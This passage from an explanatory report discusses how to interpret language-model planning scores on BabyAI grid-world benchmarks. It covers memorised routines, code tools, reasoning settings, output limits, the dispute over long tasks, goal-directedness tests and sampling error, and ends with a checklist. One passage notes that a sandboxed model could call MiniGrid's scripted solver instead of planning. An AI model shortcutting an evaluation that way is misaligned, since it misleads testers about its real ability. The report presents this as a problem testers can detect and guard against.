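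A model may solve a new layout, even in a large maze, by following a practised routine. If it has trained on thousands of solver recordings, it may have learned to fetch the matching key, open the door and drop the key, whatever the layout. Xi and colleagues' models, which scored between 92% and 97% after training on the same kinds of missions, may have learned something similar. Such a routine is a legitimate skill, but the score is then weak evidence of how the model would plan in a world it hadn't practised in.

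A tester can check for memorised missions by comparing scores on published and new seeds, but checking for practised routines requires changing the environment itself. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) made such a change by replacing every meaningful name in 360 newly generated planning problems with a random string. The number solved fell from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 205 to 152 for GPT-5.

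Even after renaming, Gemini often identified the puzzle from its structure, recognising Sokoban, for example, as a grid game about pushing boxes. But it never recognised four of the eight kinds of problem, and across those four it solved only seven fewer problems after renaming. Its success therefore can't have depended mainly on recognising a familiar puzzle.

In BabyAI, a tester could replace "key" and "door" with invented words, or go further and change a rule, for example by saying in the prompt that a red key opens blue doors and a blue key opens red ones. A model following a routine it had already learned would fetch the key that matches the door. The tester should also run the ordinary version of each mission, because a strange rule can cause mistakes even in a model without such a routine.

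### Search and code tools

Malek and colleagues point out that the OmniBot's breadth-first search solves every mission in Plan, their route-planning task. The search takes only a short program, so a model that can run code could write the program and copy out the answer.

A perfect score would then show that the model understood the rules well enough to program them, while the computer did the searching. That ability is useful, and it isn't trivial for missions with keys, because the program must also track what the agent is carrying and where it has put things. Many people will also use models with code tools. But the score would no longer show whether the model can find a route by reasoning, so it wouldn't be comparable with a score earned without tools.

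ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a model doing this without being told how. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games. In one setup, GPT-6 Astra could run code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote a maze solver, then programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats results from this setup as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

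The MiniGrid library includes BabyAI's scripted solver, so a model in a sandbox with MiniGrid installed could call the solver instead of planning. The tester should remove the library from the sandbox or check the logs for calls to the solver.

### Low scores without a planning failure

The amount of reasoning a model does before answering can greatly change its score. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six reasoning settings. In the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects, the score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With reasoning switched off, it was 35.2%, higher than at low effort. In another setup, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns, the model scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

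Researchers therefore need to test a model at its highest setting to show that it *can't* plan a certain kind of mission. LLM-BabyBench's results all come from default settings, so they can't support such a claim. Claims about how a model performs in ordinary use should rest on tests at the settings people normally use.

Output limits can end a reply before the model has finished its plan, so a model that reasons in writing could run out of tokens on a mission it was about to solve. LLM-BabyBench allowed most models 8,192 tokens per reply in the Plan task, but as few as 2,048 on some levels of the other tasks.

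A model can also reach the limit because it keeps repeating itself. On the largest Plan grids, where the OmniBot needed about 24 actions, Qwen2.5-72B's failed plans averaged 1,902 actions for this reason. A higher limit would only have produced more repetition. In a few cases, a plan of 4,092 actions counted as a success because the agent happened to reach the ball along the way.

LLM-BabyBench counts unreadable replies as failures, so testers should report different kinds of failure separately. Suppose that, of 320 replies, 190 are correct, 90 contain a plan that fails, 25 stop at the output limit and 15 are unreadable. The reported score would be 59%. If the model had the right plan in all 40 incomplete or unreadable replies, its true success rate would be 72%. Rerunning those 40 tasks with a higher output limit and a clearer format would largely show how many of them the model can solve.

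Unclear conventions are harder to spot because the errors they cause look like ordinary mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 failed many missions only because it interpreted the coordinates of a subgoal differently from the OmniBot. If a strong model does badly on an easy type of mission, it is worth reading a few failed replies before drawing conclusions about its planning.

### The dispute over long tasks

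Researchers have drawn very different conclusions from models failing more often on longer tasks. Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models cannot plan by themselves and instead retrieve rough versions of plans from their training data. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans for a set of standard problems ran without errors and reached the goal. Claude 3 Opus solved 59% of one set of block-stacking problems, but none when the names of the actions and objects were misleading. Kambhampati and colleagues recommended using models to suggest plans and separate programs to check them.

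In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested newer models that reason at length before answering, using four puzzles that could be made gradually larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which moving a stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Close to that size, the models started to reason less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution method for two of the puzzles made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models hadn't developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

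*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the tests by Shojaee and colleagues confused reasoning with output limits, included unsolvable puzzles and used solution length as a measure of difficulty. River Crossing is impossible with six or more pairs of people and the three-person boat that the tests used for larger groups. The objection about output limits is weaker, because the models began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, which takes 255 moves. At roughly ten tokens per move, that answer needs about 2,500 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. The list of moves would not exceed the limit until about 13 disks.

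Shojaee and colleagues' own results support the objection about length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11.

Sinha and colleagues interpret the Tower of Hanoi results as failures of execution, since the models apply the correct method for many moves before making a mistake. When the researchers supplied the plan in a running-total task, GPT-5 could carry out 2,176 steps in one reply with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could carry out 432.

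LLM-BabyBench can help judge whether a score shows planning ability because it has separate tasks set in the same kind of world. Its Predict task tests whether a model can follow a list of actions, and its Plan task tests whether the model can write one.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a list of 26 or more actions correctly | 77% | 93% |
| Wrote a working plan, shortest known solution 21–30 actions | 48% | 60% |
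| Wrote a working plan, shortest known solution over 30 actions | 22% | 36% |

The models did worse at writing plans than at following them, which suggests that slips in execution weren't the whole problem. The comparison isn't exact, because the two tasks use different levels and Predict doesn't require a model to check for obstacles. But Claude Opus 4.6's difficulty with long detours also suggests that it had trouble finding the route.

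Kimi-K2.5 is a less clear case. Its failures were more scattered, so slips may account for more of them.

The grid-world data therefore suggest that poor planning is a more likely cause of failure than poor execution, at least for Claude. They don't support the claim that models can't plan at all, because Claude solved almost all the short missions and some that needed detours.

Sinha and colleagues can still be right about the Tower of Hanoi. That puzzle has a simple method that a model can know in advance, so the model only has to carry it out. A room full of obstacles has no such method, so the model has to search.

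### Old results and newer models

The strong 2024 claim that language models can't plan on their own is out of date. Corrêa and colleagues gave models no tools and checked every plan with a program. Of their 360 problems, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the best conventional planning program, which solved 234 with a 30-minute limit per problem.

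Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, written in a single reply, so the planning horizons of 25 to 30 actions in LLM-BabyBench are not a general limit on what language models can write. But long plans can be repetitive and easy, and the models did best on problems with repetitive actions. On Sokoban, the closest of the eight domains to BabyAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 15 of 45 problems, while the best conventional planner solved 22.

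ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on ARC-AGI-3 and took, for each level, the median number of actions among the people who completed it. In results from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. The games come with no instructions, so the model had to work out the rules and the goal as well as plan.

Astra's notes from these games look much like what a BabyAI mission requires. One recorded the turn, the agent's coordinates, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. A model that keeps such notes probably wouldn't often lose track of the agent in BabyAI. Failures by GPT-4 or GPT-4o on BabyAI don't show how Astra would perform.

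Astra's 96% on ARC-AGI-3 isn't equivalent to a BabyAI score. In ARC-AGI-3, the model sees the result of each action and can change its plan, whereas LLM-BabyBench requires the whole plan in one reply. Astra also achieved the 96% in the setup that preserves hidden reasoning.

Success in one grid game doesn't necessarily carry over to another, either. Two months later, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 failed most of their attempts at the picture-based mazes built on MiniGrid. Those mazes also came without an explanation of the rules, but the setups differ in too many other ways to tell why the results are so different. Only running the BabyAI missions would show how Astra plans in them.

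### Does the behaviour follow the goal?

A model that fetches a key and opens a door may have planned those steps because the door was in the way. Or it may collect keys out of habit, as players do in many games. A success rate on locked-door missions can't distinguish between these explanations.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested this by changing what the key was for. Their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, saw a whole MiniGrid maze as text and chose one move at a time. It collected a key by walking onto it. Arghal and colleagues ran about 100 attempts on each layout:

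| Layout | Use of the key | Reached the goal | Took the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, and a locked door on the way to the goal | necessary | 100% | 100% |
| Key, no door | none | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short paths, with a key on one | none | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths, no key | – | 75.5% | – |

The agent mostly followed the goal. It always fetched the key when it needed one, and it usually ignored the key when there was no door. But the key still influenced the agent somewhat, since 75% of its mistaken moves in the maze without a door took it towards the key.

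The maze with two paths is harder to interpret. The agent chose the path with the key about two thirds of the time, but it might have preferred that path anyway. The four-point difference in success could easily be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues also rotated, mirrored and transposed 300 mazes, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes don't make a maze harder, and none of them significantly changed the agent's performance. A model that had learned particular layouts, or that preferred moving in one direction, would probably have done worse on some of the altered mazes.

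A model that makes a bad move may have planned badly or misread the maze. To investigate this, Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. This suggests that many errors came from a faulty picture of the maze, although the classifiers identified only about 70% of cells correctly.

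BabyAI missions can test the key-collecting habit even better. The red-ball mission has a locked blue door and a blue key. In a second version with the door already open, the shortest plan would fall from 13 actions to 8, and the key would be useless. A model that fetches the key anyway will reach the ball still carrying it and fail to pick up the ball unless it drops the key first. A third version could keep the door locked and add a red key nearer to the agent. A model that plans from the layout should succeed on all three.

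A tester who mirrors a BabyAI layout has to swap "left" and "right" in any instruction that uses them, or the instruction may describe the wrong object.

### From BabyAI to other tasks

BabyAI has predictable rules, few irreversible mistakes and unambiguous instructions, so it is simpler than most of the work people want agents to do. An agent that works on someone's files may face a vague request, a program that behaves differently the second time it runs, or a deletion it can't reverse.

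Malek and colleagues suggest treating their LLM-BabyBench scores as an upper bound on how well the same models, queried in the same way, would plan in real applications. The bound may not hold for real agents, which usually see the results of their actions and in many cases can run code. They may do better than a model that has to write a whole plan without feedback, so a low score doesn't prove that a model would be a poor agent.

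There seems to be no direct evidence that BabyAI scores predict performance on other agent tasks, but there is evidence that training on a simple grid world can help a model elsewhere. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that models trained on Sokoban did better on the science game SciWorld than models trained on ALFWorld, a more realistic household simulator. Realism mattered less than how much information the environment gave about its state and how much planning it required.

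*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents* (2026) also trained agents in one environment and tested them in others. Most improved in the unfamiliar environments but still scored far lower there than in the one they had trained on, and some got worse. How much the training transferred depended heavily on the test environment. A model that scores 95% on BabyAI after training on it may therefore be only slightly better at other tasks.

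Comparing different models' scores on BabyAI and another task would be a more direct test, but it needs many models. With seven, as in LLM-BabyBench, even a correlation of 0.7 could be due to chance. Newer and larger models also tend to do better on everything, so to be useful, a BabyAI score would have to improve on a prediction of the other score from general ability alone.

### Sampling error

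Every score also depends on which missions the tester happened to use. For a score near 50% on n missions, the 95% margin of error is about 98 / √n percentage points:

| Missions | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 320 | ±5.5 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 60 | ±12.7 points |
| 20 | ±21.9 points |

LLM-BabyBench has 20 missions per level, so a model that scores 50% on one level could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 28% to 72%. Seven models and 16 levels produce 112 such scores, so a few will look unusually high or low by chance.

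Repeated attempts at the same mission shouldn't be counted as new missions. Three attempts at each of 320 missions make 960 replies, but if a model always succeeds or always fails on a mission, the second and third attempts add no information about other missions. Malek and colleagues therefore base their margins of error on the 320 missions.

The difference between two models' scores is less certain than either score. If each model had its own set of 320 missions, scores near the middle of the scale would have to differ by more than about 7.7 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Using the same missions for both models usually lowers that threshold.

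The formula is also unreliable for success rates near 0% or 100%, where Malek and colleagues recommend a Wilson interval, which stays within those limits. If a model completes all 20 missions on one level, the Wilson interval for its success rate is about 84% to 100%, so it could still fail one mission in seven on average.

More missions are easy to generate, and 500 new seeds on a level would reduce the margin of error to 4.4 points. But more missions would not correct for a biased choice of levels. A test with 10,000 one-room missions would measure one-room performance very precisely but give no information about how well a model handles locked doors.

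### A checklist for reading a reported score

1. Find out what the model had to produce: single actions with feedback, a whole route, or a list of subgoals. Check whether it saw the whole grid and which commands it could use.
2. Check what help it had, including examples, code tools, hints in the prompt and training on the same levels.
3. Look at the missions. Count how many take place in one room, and how many need a step that the instruction doesn't mention.
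4. Compare the score with what random choices, a fixed rule or a restatement of the instruction would achieve on the same missions.
5. Look for results by solution length and number of subgoals. If there is only an average, assume that it mostly reflects the short missions.
6. Make sure that every mission has a solution and that a correct answer, written by hand in the required format, passes.
7. Separate failed plans from replies that were cut off, unreadable or never returned. Read some of the failed plans for signs that the model understood a convention differently.
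8. Note the model's version, its reasoning setting and the output limit. Don't apply the result to a newer model or a higher setting.
9. Calculate the margin of error from the number of different missions, and do this separately for any level that the argument depends on.
10. For a high score, look for a second test with new seeds and altered layouts, including some where the usual key is useless. Without one, the score may reflect a practised routine.
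11. Limit the conclusion to the kind of mission tested. A claim about other agent tasks needs results from those tasks.
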